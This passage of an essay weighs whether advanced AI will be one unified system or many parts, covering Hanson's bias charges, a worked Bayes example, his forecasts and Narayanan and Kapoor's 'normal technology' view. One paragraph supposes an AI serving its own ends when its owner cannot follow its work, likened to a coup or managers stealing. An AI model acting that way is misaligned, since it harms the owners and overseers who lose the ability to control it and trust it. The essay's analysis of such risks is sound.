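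A product might have an undivided network inside a modular program because the demands on it change. If a bank has to apply a new lending rule from Monday, it can't wait for a developer to train another model, and it needs to be certain that the rule will hold. Its programmers will put the rule in the ordinary software around the model. The model's next version might handle lending better in general, but the bank would still want somewhere to change one rule without affecting the rest.

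Separate ownership is the past pattern that depends least on the limits of the human mind. Two hospitals that use the same advanced AI may still refuse to pool their patients' records, because the law forbids it or because they compete. Making the AI more intelligent doesn't remove this boundary, although merging the hospitals would.

Premise 3 is therefore strong for agents and the products built around them, but weak for the inside of networks. For a firm staffed by AI, its strength depends mainly on how fast the resources needed for attention increase as the firm grows, which nobody has measured.

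### The charge of bias

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson also suggested that people may expect AI to be unified because they hold "far views" of it. The term comes from construal-level theory in psychology, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly than about near ones. He told AI Impacts that people in the "far" mode are more confident in simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, someone may feel sure of having a happy marriage one day, yet be unsure whether their present relationship will survive the next week.

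Hanson saw a similar inconsistency in surveys of AI researchers. They estimated that it would take roughly twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to become able to do almost everything. Hanson thought the two estimates should be close, since employers would replace workers with computers that could do everything more cheaply.

One experiment found almost exactly the effect that Hanson's charge requires. In 2002, Nira Liberman, Michael Sagristano and Yaacov Trope asked people to imagine an event such as a camping trip and sort a list of objects into groups. People made fewer groups when the trip was months away than when it was the coming weekend. But a 2022 reanalysis by Maximilian Maier and colleagues, which corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, concluded that psychologists had substantially overestimated both the size of such effects and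 the evidence for them. Sorting camping equipment is also very different from making judgements about AI as a specialist like Shah, who works with it every day.

Before Hanson, McCluskey had suggested a related bias, that decentralised systems are harder to imagine, so people accept markets only after a lot of evidence, such as the collapse of communism. He gave this explanation little weight because Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, did not seem especially likely to underestimate markets. Hanson called it "crazy cultish" to rely so heavily on how well two particular people resist bias.

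McCluskey added in the comments that people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, tended to be comfortable with markets but expected software to be very centralised. If a general difficulty with decentralised systems explained their view of AI, they should have distrusted markets too. Hanson told another reader that libertarian sympathies don't always protect people from this bias, since most libertarians distrust large firms like everybody else. That may be true, but it makes the charge of bias hard to test, because a person's attitude to markets can no longer count as evidence against it.

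McCluskey's estimates also don't fit the charge well. He was about 85% confident that Drexler's claims about modularity were close enough to right, but only about 55% confident that human oversight could be fast enough to compete with a unified agent. His main worry was speed, a practical detail of the kind that people in "far" mode supposedly neglect.

Proof of a bias would be a reason to trust people's first impressions less, but it would not show that those impressions are wrong. Hanson could have the same bias, because the idea that intelligence consists of many small tools is also a simple theory about something distant. Whether the causes of structure apply to AI does not depend on what people find easy to imagine.

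### How the same evidence can divide people

Two people can also keep disagreeing when neither is biased. Suppose Ana and Ben are considering whether one undivided system will do most of the world's valuable work. Both learn that single networks have replaced hand-designed stages in machine translation.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in one system before the evidence | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of the evidence if there will be one system | 80% | 90% |
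| Chance of the evidence if there will be many parts | 60% | 30% |
| Belief in one system after the evidence | 13% | 75% |

Bayes' rule gives the last row. Ana multiplies her 10% by 80% to get 0.08, and her 90% belief in many parts by 60% to get 0.54. Her new belief is 0.08 divided by the sum of the two products, or 13%. Ben's products are 0.45 and 0.15, which gives 75%. The gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 62, although both accept the evidence and have reasoned correctly.

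They disagree much more about the third row than about the second. Ana, like Hanson, thinks integration rises and falls in particular kinds of system, so she would often expect such a change even in a world of many parts. Ben thinks cheaper computing pushes everything in one direction. If Ana accepted Ben's estimates in the second and third rows, her belief would rise to 25% instead of 13%. They would make more progress by discussing why translation changed than by accusing each other of bias.

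Ben could also read too much into his evidence. If he treated vision, speech, translation and Go as four independent cases of equal strength, he would end up almost 99% confident, but most of that confidence would be unjustified if they all had the same cause.

### Hanson since ChatGPT

Hanson kept his general approach after capable language models arrived. In *AI risk, again* (2023), written a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he noted how many people it had alarmed. The next month, in the Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he wrote that he expected rapid but mostly gradual change under "lawful capitalism". He expected many organisations to supply many AIs, and the best AI in each area to face similarly able competitors.

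He argued that economics would apply to AI, though he admitted that readers might think it irrelevant to something so different from people. Most economic theory, he said, already describes abstract agents who always make the best possible move, so an AI that came closer to this ideal would fit the theory better than people do. He also thought AIs would behave roughly like humans, because developers would design them for roles that humans had shaped.

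This is a good answer for theories about trade and rivalry, but not for theories of why firms stay small, which mostly depend on the limits of managers and the difficulty of trusting people. Theories of perfect agents carry over to AI more easily, but they are less useful for predicting how large an AI firm would grow.

The essay compared the worst likely failures to a military coup, or to managers stealing from a firm's owners. Hanson thought such failures usually spare the rest of the world. He accepted that an AI might serve itself if its owner couldn't follow its work, as human managers sometimes do, but he knew of no economic research showing that this problem gets worse as the agent becomes more intelligent than its employer. However, the research he had in mind is about people, whose intelligence differs by much less than the gap he was discussing. He also made a new charge of bias,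 that people were "othering" AI by treating it as a dangerous outsider, as they have often treated other groups of people.

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, published when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson gave 2150 as his median estimate for human-level AI and was "pretty sure" it would not arrive within thirty years. Impressive demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and one had persuaded him to leave physics for AI research in 1983. He paid more attention to how much the economy spent on AI compared with human workers, and it spent very little on AI. Once cheap human-level AI arrived, he expected the economy to double every few months instead of every 15 years, because factories could then make everything they needed, including their workforce.

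These dates show the risk in choosing a reference class. Earlier demonstrations had led to little, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. Hanson's forecast, which almost rules out human-level AI for thirty years, looks much less safe than when he made it. The trend he prefers, the share of spending that goes to AI, could miss such a change until late because it starts to rise only after AI has become useful. This is a reason to be careful with his claim that past patterns of progress will continue, but it doesn't refute his view of how AI will be structured, which rests on different evidence.

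Hanson later returned to software in *Is AGI Far?*, a February 2024 episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, where he compared human brains and language models with legacy software, old programs that companies keep because they are hard to replace. The episode's outline mentions human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, somewhat earlier than 2150. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he explained why large bodies of code inevitably "rot" and discussed with the host whether languages and corporations do too. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, a later discussion of AI as humanity's descendants, he still expected capitalism and competition to survive.

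At present, AI developers can avoid much of the rot by training a new network. If they had to keep repairing the same one for decades, rot would be a strong reason to expect structure in AI. The programs, records and working habits that customers build up around a model are harder to replace than the network, so Hanson's comparison fits them better than it fits the weights.

### The pace of organisations

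Some researchers expect the people and institutions around AI to determine how quickly it changes the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor placed AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They accepted that it could transform society, but argued that people should not think of it as a separate, highly autonomous species.

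In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than any limits on its abilities will. In one of their examples, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

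Their argument gives Hanson indirect support. Hospitals, courts and companies are already separate and have established ways of dealing with one another, and an AI that they adopt slowly will have to fit into these arrangements. Even if a single model could do all the work of a drug company, an independent regulator would still have to review its results. These arrangements affect how people use AI for as long as the institutions keep their authority, but they have much less effect on what is inside the model or how many companies can afford to train one.

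Their forecast has a condition much like Hanson's. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the "normal technology" view holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance from AI that improves itself. He doubted that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, but he took self-improvement seriously. An AI developer also depends on fewer outside institutions than a drug company does, because it can test a new training method on its own computers without recruiting patients or asking a regulator.

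Kapoor and colleagues are therefore trying to measure how close AI has come to automating AI research. They argue that most tests use tasks whose results are easy to check, and that AI is improving faster on these than on open-ended work. In their first trial, leading agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. The team plans to repeat the trial regularly with newer models.
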